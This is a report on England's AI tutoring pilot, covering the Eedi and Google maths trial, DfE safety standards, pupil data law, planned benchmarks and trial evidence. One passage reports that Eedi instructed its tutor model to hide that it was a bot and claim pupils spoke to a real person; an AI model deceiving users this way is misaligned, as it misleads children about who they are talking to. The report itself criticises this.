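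The most common problem that human tutors corrected in the 2025 trial was that the model kept asking questions for too long. Of the messages they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace, often because the pupil was getting frustrated. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to leave while the model was still asking them to explain their thinking. The model's instructions allowed it either to let such pupils go or to check that they had not guessed. An experienced teacher often judges which to do from a pupil's face or tone of voice, which a text chat does not convey.

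### Why an ordinary chatbot gives the answer away

A general model first learns to predict text, in which answers often closely follow questions. Developers then train it further on people's judgements of which replies are better, and most people who ask a question prefer a complete answer. That suits an adult who wants a spreadsheet fixed much better than a pupil, who learns through the effort of solving the problem. Eedi designed its limits in response to research in which students with an unrestricted AI tutor did worse once they had to work without it.

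Written instructions are the cheapest way to change this behaviour. The platform sends them to the model before the pupil's first message, often with examples of good replies. Eedi's instructions include sample questions, closing remarks and responses to rude pupils. But a model does not follow instructions perfectly, particularly over a long conversation or when a pupil keeps pressing for the answer. Instructions can also be wrong. Eedi told its model to use a creative variety of emojis, and almost all of the human tutors' smallest edits deleted or changed an emoji.

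Eedi told the model to hide the fact that it was a bot, and one of the stock replies to rude pupils reminded them that they were speaking to a real person. This was roughly true in the trial, since a human approved each message and pupils knew that their tutors might use AI. The instruction could not carry over to a tool that pupils use alone, because the claim would then be a lie.

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Developers typically collect examples of good tutoring conversations and adjust the model's internal numbers until it produces similar replies more often. They may also ask teachers to compare pairs of replies, then train the model towards the ones teachers prefer. The model in the trial, LearnLM, was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had fine-tuned for teaching. Google has since built those abilities into its main Gemini models, so a small company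 can now get some of the benefit without training its own model, though it then depends on a model that Google can change.

Ordinary chatbots increasingly have a guided mode for tutoring too. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) has commissioned trials for 2027 that include a comparison of the guided and standard modes of Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini. A school's tool can lock the guided mode on, but a pupil doing homework can still open a standard chatbot in another tab.

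Retrieval makes the content more accurate and closer to the curriculum, but it does not stop the model from giving the answer away. It can make this easier, because in Eedi's design the material the model receives includes the correct working. The developers accept that risk because a tutor without the working is more likely to get the maths wrong.

### Checking the reply

In the 2025 trial, 17 qualified teachers checked the AI tutor's drafts and could approve, edit or replace every one. They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Google and Eedi report no harmful messages and five factual errors, about one in 700. However, the companies looked for errors among the messages that teachers had changed, so they could have missed a mistake that a teacher approved.

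The pilot's tools could not be supervised this way for every pupil at home. If the 4,000 or so pupils in the partner schools each received ten messages a week, an error rate of one in 700 would mean nearly 60 wrong messages. Newer models are much better at maths than the one in the trial, so wrong sums may be a smaller problem than bad timing. About one draft in four needed more than a trivial change. If those drafts were spread evenly, most conversations with five messages from the tutor would contain at least one.

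Software can do some of the checking. It can calculate 2r² − 4r and compare the result with the draft. It can also block any reply that contains "16", but this would miss "double 8" and block a harmless mention of question 16. A second AI model can judge whether a draft gives too much away or is condescending, but this takes extra time and money, and the second model may miss the same problems as the first. Safety filters also run at this stage. None of these checks can easily detect that a pupil is fed up.

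### What reaches the teacher

i.AI wants tools to show teachers how well pupils have understood a lesson and where they may have gaps, according to *AI Classroom Tutors*. Eedi's platform already shows misconceptions for the whole class and for individual pupils, along with measures of effort and skill. Teachers can then put a suitable question to the class or to a small group. If nine pupils in Rose's class got the same subtraction wrong in their homework, the teacher can spend the first five minutes of the next lesson on it.

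John Nichols, president of the Tutors' Association, told Kenney that one teacher would not have the capacity to look at every interaction in detail. A teacher with five classes of 30 pupils would have 150 conversations to read after a single homework. The teacher therefore depends on the software's summary, which leaves things out and can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. For example, it could describe Rose as having "mastered" negative numbers whether she gave two correct answers unaided or needed heavy hints for both.

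The tool could reduce this problem by reporting the two kinds of answer separately and linking each claim to the conversation behind it, so that a teacher who doubts a claim could check it in seconds. The tool should also show which pupils did not use the tutor, since it will have no misconceptions to report for a pupil who never logs in.

### Shared labels and pupil records

Only the tool that holds Rose's record can use it. If her school changes supplier, the new tutor has to find her weak spots again. The same happens if she uses one company's tool for maths and another's for science, where she also has to rearrange equations. A school with two years of records in one product has a reason to stay with it even if a better one comes along.

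i.AI and the DfE are looking at this problem from both ends, according to *AI Classroom Tutors*. They want to work out what data an AI tool needs to have a rounded picture of a pupil, and how to keep the data it produces from getting stuck in a single supplier's product. When i.AI's page was archived in early July, this work was still in the discovery stage.

Companies could easily copy files from one tool to another, but interpreting the data would be harder. One tool's "80% in algebra" might be a predicted quiz score, while another's might be the probability that a pupil has a skill. "Algebra" might also cover different topics in each tool. The planned digital curriculum could solve this second problem by giving every topic a standard label that all tools can use. If it also records how topics depend on one another, a tutor could identify earlier work on negative numbers as a possible cause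 of Rose's difficulty with 2r² − 4r.

Shared labels would not make the scores comparable. It might work better to pass on the evidence behind them: the question, the pupil's answer and how much help the pupil had before answering. Each tool could then make its own estimate. But companies may not want to reveal their questions to competitors, and a full history contains far more personal information than a score, which raises legal questions about data protection.

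An AI tutor will also need more than the digital curriculum to follow a class. The National Curriculum sets out what pupils should learn over several years, but schools decide the order. One school may teach a topic in October that another leaves until May. To match a pupil's homework, the tutor needs the school's own teaching plan, which may be a spreadsheet that a head of department updates by hand.

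### Beyond maths

Google and Eedi attribute their tutor's performance partly to working in maths, where questions had exact answers, a small set of wrong answers, and tested explanations of how pupils arrive at each. They say the trial offers limited evidence about more interpretive work in subjects such as history or literature. The government also wants tutors for science, English and modern foreign languages, and different steps in tutoring are difficult in each subject.

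In science, calculations work much as they do in maths. Explanations are harder, because pupils are often half right. A pupil might write that a heavy ball falls faster than a light one because gravity pulls harder on it. Gravity does pull harder on the heavy ball, but that ball also needs more force to speed up, so without air resistance the two fall together. A tool that just marks the answer wrong may lead the pupil to drop the part that was true. Science tutors also need to match the school's exam board, since each board has its own specification and mark schemes. Oxford University Press, which is outside the pilot, started with a single exam board's science GCSEs, as it explained in *Offering AI-powered interactive revision with Oxford Revise Exam Tutor* (2025).

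English has the fewest fixed answers. Two pupils can give opposite readings of how J. B. Priestley presents Mr Birling in *An Inspector Calls*, a popular GCSE text, and both do well. Knowledge tracing is hard to apply because there is no short list of wrong answers with a misconception behind each, and it is not clear what would count as a guess or a slip. Retrieval is also difficult because the play is still in copyright and a company needs permission to store the whole text. A model that can't look up the text may misquote it. It is better for the tutor to ask which word in the quotation made Birling seem arrogant than to rewrite a paragraph that the pupil can hand in. In Pearson's *Study smarter*, about the company's GCSE practice tool, a Year 11 pupil who tried the pilot version said that pupils struggle with writing topics and have much less to support them.

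In languages, the tutor has to decide which mistakes to point out. A pupil who writes "j'ai allé au cinéma" has used the wrong auxiliary verb for "je suis allé", or "je suis allée" if she is a girl. In a grammar exercise, the tutor should ask which verb goes with "aller". In a conversation about the weekend, it may do better to reply naturally with the correct form and keep the pupil talking, even though that gives the answer away. The tutor's own French has to stay within what the class has learned, or the pupil will spend the time decoding it. Pronunciation mistakes are harder to catch because developers usually build speech recognition to work out what a speaker meant. If it turns a badly pronounced word into the correct one on the screen, the pupil gets credit for something a French listener might not have understood.

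## Safety standards, pupil data and the national benchmarks

Each pioneer's tool must meet the product safety standards that the Department for Education (DfE) publishes for generative AI products in schools and colleges. The DfE first issued them in January 2025 as "expectations". *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of DfE slides, lists the work that followed: interviews with experts, a review of research, and discussions in schools with over 1,000 pupils.

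The Department for Education's current text, *Generative AI*, dates from 19 January 2026 and has 13 headings. Four are new: cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026), Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which reported on the pupils' discussions, suspected that many tools already in schools would not meet the new standards.

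The standards contain few numbers. Filtering, for example, must work "effectively and reliably", but the DfE does not say how many harmful replies in 10,000 would be too many. Whoever checks a tool therefore has to devise much of the test.

### Filtering, alerts and security

A tool for pupils must stop them from generating or seeing harmful content throughout a conversation, however long it is. The filter has to handle images, other languages and misspellings, and work on a pupil's own phone when they log in with a school account. It also has to take account of context. *An Inspector Calls*, a GCSE text, is about the suicide of a young woman, Eva Smith, so a filter that blocks every mention of suicide would stop a Year 10 class from using the tool to discuss the play.

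A tester could send the same harmful request as the first message and as the fortieth, in plain English, in misspelt English and in Polish. The tester should also ask harmless questions about the play and count how many the tool refuses, because a tool that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

The tool must record what pupils type and what it replies. When it blocks something, it must tell the pupil why and alert staff. Signs that a pupil may be at risk go to the designated safeguarding lead (the member of staff responsible for child protection). The supplier must confirm that person's contact details before the tool goes live.

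Anyone with a test account can type a worrying message and see whether the alert arrives. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the 500 pupils in one pioneer's partner schools each send ten messages a week, and the software wrongly flags 1% of those messages. That would produce 50 false alerts a week, or about 13 to 17 per school if there are three or four schools. A safeguarding lead who gets that many may start to skim them. The DfE wants reports that do not burden staff too much, but it sets no limit on false alarms.

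Security covers passwords, updates, permissions and protection against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its rules). Companies have to test every new version or model before release. If a tutor runs on another company's model, the DfE holds the school's supplier responsible for the whole product. Medly AI would have to retest whenever one of its seven language models changed. A school could ask for dated test results for the exact version it is about to use.

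To meet the requirements on purpose, testing and governance, companies produce a stated purpose, evidence for any claims about the product, a risk assessment, a complaints procedure and published safety policies. An assessor can quickly confirm that these documents exist, but needs longer to find out whether the company tested its tool with a realistic range of children, as the DfE expects, or mainly with confident readers who enjoy trying new software.

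### Making pupils do the thinking

The section on cognitive development covers cognitive offloading, where pupils let the tool do the thinking they would have learned from. By default, a tool must not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should ask the pupil to try a first step or explain what they understand, then offer a hint, then more detail. It may give a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". If the product also has a mode that gives answers freely, such as a research assistant, there must be some obstacle to switching to it, or a teacher must approve the switch.

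These rules are specific enough to test by script. The script could pose as a pupil, demand the value of 2r² − 4r in 50 different ways, and count how often the tool reveals it. Judging what counts as a genuine attempt is harder. A pupil who types "idk" has not made one, but one who types "7" may have guessed, or worked for five minutes and gone wrong. If the tool accepts any number, pupils will soon learn to type one, but requiring full working will annoy those who made an honest slip.

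The restriction on worked examples is more debatable. Teachers often open a new topic with a complete example, because pupils cannot attempt a problem using a method they have never seen. The DfE allows exceptions only in "specific cases, such as the review of prior knowledge", so it is unclear whether a tutor may start with one for a pupil who missed the lesson.

Tools must also report to teachers how often pupils ask for this kind of help and how much of it they get. The DfE's signs of offloading include clicking a button to reveal the solution, accepting an auto-complete suggestion that fills in most of the answer, and pasting text into the answer box. Checking for pasted text will flag a pupil who copied from ChatGPT, but also one who wrote her essay in Word. Suppliers must also publish a child-development impact plan with the outcomes they will measure and the dates on which they will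 review them.

### Attachment, distress and flattery

The DfE does not want pupils to treat the tool as a person. It expects suppliers to avoid phrases such as "I think", and names or avatars that suggest a personality. It makes an exception for short, clearly marked role play, for instance when a pupil practises ordering food in French.

Many existing products would have to change. Third Space Learning, which is outside the pilot, sells a spoken AI maths tutor called Skye. It has also published a guide to help schools check tools against the 13 standards (Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*). Skye's human first name and voice are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the rule, though the company could argue that a brand name does not imply personhood. ElevenLabs's synthetic voices raise a similar question. Eedi's 2025 instructions told the model to hide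 that it was a bot, which would now break the rule against misleading users.

Tools need default time limits. At a hard limit the session ends, and the pupil cannot start another until a teacher or administrator resets it. The DfE does not suggest a length for these limits. A pupil who reaches a hard limit while revising in the evening could be locked out until morning. Tools also must not try to prolong a conversation that a pupil wants to end, and may question pupils persistently only for a clear teaching purpose.

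The mental health section requires tools to look for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, phrases like "no one will help", a sudden rise in requests for help, or a burst of use at night. Depending on what it detects, the tool should point the pupil to support or alert the safeguarding lead. It must always direct the pupil to human help and must never suggest secrecy. A child psychologist could test detection by writing messages that mix real warning signs with quotations from set texts. Counting missed cases and false alarms separately would show how well the tool detects distress, but not whether anyone reads an alert sent late at night.

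The DfE prohibits flattery, unjustified confidence, appeals to guilt, claims that a pupil's classmates have already finished, and nudges towards paid features as forms of manipulation. A completion badge is acceptable. To check for flattery, a tester can submit a weak paragraph and a strong one and compare the praise, or insist that a wrong answer is right and see whether the tool agrees.

### Who enforces the standards

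The standards are guidance rather than law, though ministers have sometimes made them sound stronger. Bailey (2026), in *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament, described them as safeguards that developers "must meet". Another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, says the DfE continues "to encourage industry" to comply. No regulator enforces the standards as a whole, and a company that ignores them breaks the law only if it also breaches one of the laws they draw on.

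The pioneers have less freedom because the UK government's April call for bids made meeting the standards a condition of the programme. The standards are therefore most likely a term of each £300,000 contract. If so, the department that holds the contracts could enforce the standards by withholding money or ending the agreement, but it is not yet clear which department that is.

The most relevant laws are data protection law, enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Online Safety Act, enforced by Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Act applies to generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites, so a tutor that answers from a fixed library and keeps each pupil's conversation separate would probably fall outside it. Schools themselves have had to provide suitable filtering and monitoring since 2016, as Powell points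 out in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, so buying an approved product does not end their responsibility.

Campaigners wanted binding rules for suppliers. The government rejected amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have introduced them, and promised only to "consider consulting" on certification, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*.

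The DfE opened a consultation on 10 November 2026. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the department would run the certification scheme itself and might make taking part a legal requirement if too few companies joined. The proposals cover both AI tutoring tools and the systems that hold schools' records, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

A certificate will be more useful if assessors try the product themselves. The EDDS Institute told MPs in written evidence that existing schemes rely heavily on vendors' documents and do little to check independently how a system behaves. Assessors will also need to agree on what the standards mean. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited people to submit imagined products that meet the standards, fail them or are borderline, for an online guide that the university is preparing with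 the DfE.

### What happens to a pupil's essay

Suppose Amir, a 14-year-old in Year 10, writes an essay on who is to blame for Eva Smith's death. His school uses an English tutor made by one of the pioneers. In his conclusion he compares Eva with his aunt, who became ill after losing her job.

Before Amir logs in, the school and the company need a contract that divides responsibility between them. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. When the tool comments on Amir's essay for his school, the school is the controller and the company is its processor. If the tool runs on another firm's language model, that firm is usually a further processor. For high-risk uses of data, the law also requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is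 a written analysis of the risks. A school can hardly do this without the supplier's help, because it did not build the software.

When Amir pastes in his essay, the tool sends it to the model, perhaps on servers abroad, and the privacy notice has to explain this in language a 14-year-old can follow. The tool logs the essay and its reply, marks the pasting as possible offloading, and may flag the passage about suicide. It should tell his teacher if he is sharing a lot about his private life, without passing on what he wrote. The DfE wants tools to record every input but store as little personal information as possible, and both rules apply to the remark about his aunt. Suppliers will probably have to delete logs quickly and limit who can open them.

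The company then decides to use Amir's essay to improve its marking. Because it has chosen this purpose itself, it becomes a controller for that use of his data and needs a lawful basis, meaning a legal ground for using personal data. A school can usually rely on its public task of educating pupils, but a company often cannot. The Digital Futures Commission, a research project on children's lives online, welcomed ICO guidance that explains when public task is unlikely to be an appropriate basis for suppliers. According to the DfE's standards, the ICO currently regards "legitimate interest" as the likely basis for generative AI products that children use. The company would then have to weigh its interest against Amir's, but it would not need consent from him or his parents.

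The parental veto comes mainly from copyright rather than data protection law. The government promised in April that nobody would train AI models on pupils' work without parental permission, and the DfE's standards set a similar rule based on copyright. Amir owns the copyright in his essay. Because he is under 18, the DfE expects a company to ask his parent or guardian before it uses the essay to train a model or develop a product. This matters most if the company removes his name and the detail about his aunt, because a truly anonymous essay falls outside data protection law but Amir still owns the copyright.

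The April promise covers pupils' "work", which may or may not include Amir's chat messages and the time he spent on each paragraph. It leaves open how parents will give permission, and whether a pupil whose parents refuse can still use the tool. Companies also need parents' decisions before training starts, because removing an essay's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the essay from a database.

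The ICO's children's code sets further rules for online services that children are likely to use, such as strong privacy settings by default. It would apply if a pupil signed up for a tutor at home. It generally does not apply when a school provides the tool and the company acts only on the school's instructions, but it does once the company uses pupils' data for its own purposes. Under the DfE's standards, suppliers that process personal data should follow the code, so schools whose suppliers comply do not have to settle whether it applies.

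For *Edtech examined* (2026), the ICO audited 28 companies whose products are widely used in UK schools. Almost 70% failed to recognise when they had become controllers of children's information (Turner, *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children’s Data*). Nearly three quarters could not prove that their additional use of data was fair (Schools Week, *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*). Some had trained AI features on pupils' information (Government Technology, *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*).

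The ICO did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any pioneer was among them. The audits were voluntary, and companies that refuse one may well have worse practices than those that accept. The 5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology* argues that some suppliers have left schools legally responsible for decisions the suppliers made.

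These rules may change before the tools become generally available to schools. Burges Salmon's *ICO spotlight on edtech* reports that the audits did not consider the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which adds "higher protection matters" for children to the law on how companies design their services. MLex's *UK EdTech providers fall short on protecting children's data, regulator finds* (2026) reports that the regulator is also preparing a code for education technology. Pioneers that write their school contracts now may have to revise them in 2027.

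### How the national benchmarks would work

The safety standards apply to finished products, and i.AI is building separate benchmarks, the Sovereign Education Benchmarks, for the AI models inside them. It plans to give models realistic classroom situations about teaching or safeguarding and score the replies against criteria it is writing with hundreds of teachers. Models would have to reach "minimum standards" before schools try tools built on them, according to *AI Classroom Tutors*.

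In early July, i.AI's page listed no test situations, scores or pass mark. The government had said in April that companies would begin testing in schools that summer. If they did, some pupils may have used the tools before i.AI had a benchmark for screening the models.

Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the DfE awarded a consultancy £300,000 to write national standards for how teachers should use AI and other technology. This contract is unrelated to the scoring of AI models, though its description is confusingly similar and its value happens to match that of a pioneer's contract.

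An invented example shows how a benchmark like i.AI's could work. Rose, the imaginary pupil in Eedi's instructions, has been asked for the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2 and has answered 0 instead of 16. She types, "just tell me, I've got football in ten minutes". Teachers score three possible replies on four criteria they have agreed, each worth up to two points.

| Criterion | "It's 16. Enjoy football!" | "−2 squared is −4, so check your subtraction." | "Quick check first: what is r² on its own?" |
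|---|---|---|---|
| The maths is correct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The pupil still has to think | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The reply helps find the faulty step | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The reply suits the pupil's age and hurry | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 8 | 4 (50%) | 4 (50%) | 7 (88%) |

With a pass mark of 75%, only the reply that asks about r² passes. The other two both score 50%, although one is accurate but unhelpful and the other teaches the pupil something false. i.AI could give accuracy more weight, or fail any reply that contains wrong maths.

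An average score can hide safeguarding failures. A model that averages 95% on 90 teaching situations and scores zero on ten safeguarding situations still gets 85.5% overall. A separate pass mark for safeguarding would prevent this. Ruling out rare failures also takes many test situations. If a model handles 300 safeguarding situations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 situations without a failure.

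### When teachers disagree

Criteria are only useful if different teachers apply them in roughly the same way. Suppose two teachers each judge whether 100 replies are acceptable. They accept the same 60 and reject the same 20, so they agree on 80. Of the other 20, 12 are accepted only by the first teacher and 8 only by the second.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The first teacher accepts 72% of replies and the second 68%. If they judged at random at those rates, both would accept 0.72 × 0.68, or 49%, and both would reject 0.28 × 0.32, or 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

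kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Researchers conventionally call 0.52 moderate.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when bad replies are rare, as they should be in safeguarding. Suppose that, of 100 replies, both teachers accept 91, both reject one, and each rejects four that the other accepts. They agree 92% of the time, more than in the previous example, but kappa is only about 0.16. They agree on just one of the nine replies that either of them rejected, so a benchmark built on their judgements would be unreliable at identifying dangerous replies.

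Teachers sometimes give different scores because a criterion is poorly worded, which i.AI can fix. In other cases they disagree about what the tutor should do. For example, some would let a pupil go to football and return to the problem the next day, while others would insist on one question first. If one teacher awards 0 and another 2, an average of 1 reflects neither view, so it may be better to leave such situations out of the pass mark.

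i.AI also wants to assess new models rapidly, which it could hardly do if teachers had to mark every reply by hand. It will probably need a second AI model as the marker. Before relying on it, i.AI should check that the marker agrees with teachers about as well as they agree with one another.

### Other tutoring benchmarks

Researchers published several benchmarks of this kind in 2025. Maxime Lelièvre and colleagues gave 97 models multiple-choice questions from Chilean exams for teachers, and the models scored between 28% and 89%. The data company Scale AI created a more practical test, TutorBench, which has 1,490 situations where a model must explain something, comment on a pupil's work or give a hint. An AI marker scored each reply against criteria that experts had written for that situation, and none of the 16 leading models scored above 56%. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable,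 but recognising good teaching in a list of options appears to be much easier than producing it.

MathTutorBench, from a team led by Jakub Macina, measured models' skill at maths separately from their skill at teaching it. The models that solved problems best were not necessarily the best tutors, and tutoring became harder as conversations grew longer.

Newer and much stronger models have since replaced those tested, so TutorBench's 56% doesn't show what the pioneers can build now. The gap between solving problems and teaching is more likely to last, because developers can train a model to give right answers far more easily than to judge when to withhold them. None of the three benchmarks centres on England's curriculum or on safeguarding, so i.AI has a reason to build its own.

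### What a model's score leaves out

Pupils will use finished products, which combine a model with instructions and filters. Two pioneers could build on the same model, and so share a benchmark score, yet one tool might refuse to discuss *An Inspector Calls* while the other gives away answers after the third request. Good instructions and checks can also turn a model that did poorly on its own into a working tutor. i.AI could test finished products in the same situations, but it would have to repeat the tests each time a company changed its instructions, filters or model.

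Test situations lose their value if they are published and developers train on them. i.AI could keep some secret, but then teachers and companies outside the programme could not judge whether those were fair.

Despite the UK government's January promise to parents and teachers, i.AI does not currently intend schools to use the benchmarks to judge which tools are suitable. A headteacher choosing between two products would learn little from knowing that both models had passed.

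A score also doesn't measure whether pupils learn. The question about r² got seven points out of eight because teachers expect it to help. Testing whether it does would require giving the pupil a similar problem a week later, without the tutor.

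## What trials have found about human and AI tutoring

Ministers cited a figure of five months' extra progress for the AI tutoring plan, which comes from the Education Endowment Foundation's (EEF's) review of human tutoring. When the government announced the plan, Chantler-Hicks quoted the charity's chief executive, Becky Francis, saying the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". Researchers have since published many more trials, including one of a pioneer's product with GCSE pupils in England.

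### Where the five months come from

The Education Endowment Foundation's *One to one tuition* averages the results of 123 studies in which a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult gave one pupil intensive support. The charity last updated the review in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Tuition worked best in sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks, which comes to between 15 and 25 hours over the full ten weeks.

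An estimate of five months' progress is too high for much of what the pilot covers, even with a human tutor. Tutored pupils gained about six months in primary schools but four in secondary schools, and six months in literacy but only two in maths. In the studies done in England, pupils eligible for free school meals typically gained more than others, which is encouraging for a programme aimed at them.

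The EEF rates the evidence as moderate. Many of the studies had no independent evaluator, and organisations that evaluate their own programmes tend to report larger effects. The results also vary widely, for reasons the EEF could not identify.

The months are a translation of effect sizes. Suppose tutored pupils average 54 marks on a test, similar pupils without a tutor average 50, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) is 10 marks:

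effect size = (54 − 50) ÷ 10 = 0.40

The Education Endowment Foundation measures effects in "additional months' progress", a unit its *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023) introduces to schools. The guide's table converts an effect size of 0.36 to 0.44 to five months, 0.27 to 0.35 to four, 0.19 to 0.26 to three and 0.10 to 0.18 to two. It equates one standard deviation with roughly a year of progress. Younger children improve by about that much in a year on standardised tests, but teenagers improve by much less, so an effect of 0.40 represents more than five months of normal progress for a 15-year-old. Other organisations convert the same effect sizes into very different amounts of time.

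### When England paid for human tutors

The National Tutoring Programme began in November 2020 to help pupils catch up after the pandemic closed schools. It tested whether tutoring works as well nationally as it does in studies. The government subsidised tuition, much of it in small groups. In the first year, according to the Education Endowment Foundation, schools could also buy 15 hours of one-to-one tuition for an average of £167 to £180 per pupil, or about £11 to £12 an hour. Ofsted's *Independent review of tutoring in schools* (2023) cited an expected gain of around four months' progress from frequent, well-targeted tuition in small groups.

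The measured gains were far smaller. The National Foundation for Educational Research, which evaluated the programme, found that disadvantaged pupils in participating schools made no more progress on average in the first year than similar pupils elsewhere. Many of those pupils had received no tutoring, so the average could have hidden a real benefit to those who did. In the second year, the evaluators found small gains, of around a month's progress at most, from tutoring that schools organised themselves. Pandemic absences and changes of provider hampered the programme, and a national programme cannot be limited to the keenest schools and tutors, as studies often are.

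Ministers had designed the programme as a temporary recovery measure and reduced the subsidy over time. It ended in the summer of 2024, and the government expected schools to pay for tutoring after that from the pupil premium, their extra funding for disadvantaged pupils. The Labour government elected that July did not bring the programme back.

### Two pioneers' tools in the classroom

Eedi, a pioneer in the programme, and Google, which has left it, tested their supervised maths tutor in five UK secondary schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025. The trial randomly assigned 91 pupils in Years 9 and 10 to receive a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question in a unit wrong, and another 74 to receive a live chat instead. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or supervise the AI's drafts.

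*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports three results, and the first two are about the topic the pupil had just had help with.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on second try | Any later question in the unit right | First question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
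| AI with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Live help was clearly better than the hint at getting pupils through the question they were working on. The last column is a better measure of learning, because pupils answered the question it covers before getting any help with it. Pupils helped by the AI did 5.5 percentage points better on that question than those helped by human tutors, but the 95% range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so there may be no difference.

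Each unit built on the one before, and pupils could reach the next one soon after the chat. The same pupils received both kinds of tutoring. This made a small trial more informative, but it also meant that the trial could not show the effect of months with an AI tutor. Some teachers said they had picked up better questions from the AI. If they used these in their own chats, the trial would have understated the AI's advantage. The results are for an AI working with a qualified teacher, not an AI alone.

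A trial of Medly AI's product was much closer to the pilot's aims. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned pupils in Years 9 and 10 in England to revise a GCSE biology, chemistry or physics topic with Medly or in their usual way. Both groups were supposed to spend 30 minutes a week on the topic for four weeks. Some of the usual revision also used software, including Sparx Science and BBC Bitesize.

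Afterwards, pupils took a 35-mark test of GCSE-style questions that had not appeared in Medly during the trial. After adjusting for earlier scores, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks and the other group 11.39. The effect size was 0.33, with a 95% range of 0.18 to 0.48, and was positive in all three subjects.

Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 285 did not take the second, including a third of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group. If pupils who disliked Medly were more likely to skip the final test, the result would make Medly look more effective than it was. AI marked the answers and class teachers then checked them, and the markers were not independent of the trial. Medly paid for the evaluation and provided access to schools already using its platform, although the evaluators had no other connection with the company.

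Medly's effect was 0.28 for pupils eligible for free school meals and 0.35 for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the range for the eligible pupils, −0.04 to 0.59, just includes zero. At best, this suggests that Medly helped both groups by a similar amount, which would raise disadvantaged pupils' scores without narrowing the gap between them and other pupils.

### Can an AI match a human tutor?

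The best evidence that it can is from a study of adults preparing for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate courses, mainly in the United States. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring in the summer of 2026. The 2,383 participants took a maths or verbal test, were assigned to an hour of tutoring or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. Human tutors taught by video call, and AI tutors by typed chat.

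AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, which is between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. The AI tutors as a group finished 0.58 points behind the human tutors, within the margin that Northcutt and colleagues had set for calling them equivalent. The researchers could show equivalence in maths alone but not in the verbal section. The cheapest model cost about seven cents a session, compared with a reference rate of $75 for a human tutor.

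The participants were mostly university students aged 18 to 23, and the researchers removed people who rushed, made little effort or kept switching to other tabs. Many pupils in a Year 9 class would fail those checks. A human tutor can spend half of the first session getting such a pupil to try, and this study design could not measure the value of that work.

A physics trial at Harvard University produced even more favourable results for AI. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 undergraduates learn one topic at home with a tutor based on GPT-4 and another in a well-taught interactive class, in an order that varied between groups. The median learning gain was about twice as large with the AI tutor, and students typically spent 49 minutes on it, compared with an hour in class. The instructors had given the tutor careful teaching instructions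 and step-by-step solutions. Students took their tests straight after each session, so the trial does not show whether the AI tutor's advantage lasted to the end of term.

By contrast, the newest British study found that AI maths tuition was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026). Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. Similarly, Eedi's teachers in 2025 mostly corrected the AI's timing and tone, not its maths. A result for one tool does not show the limits of all AI tutors, but it is a reason not to assume that a tutor that gets the maths right will teach as well as a person.

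### Better practice scores, worse exam scores

An AI tutor can raise marks on an exercise without teaching the pupil anything. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Pupils practised maths with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of the same model that followed teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers.

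During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the book group. The ordinary chatbot's users did not realise that they had learned less.

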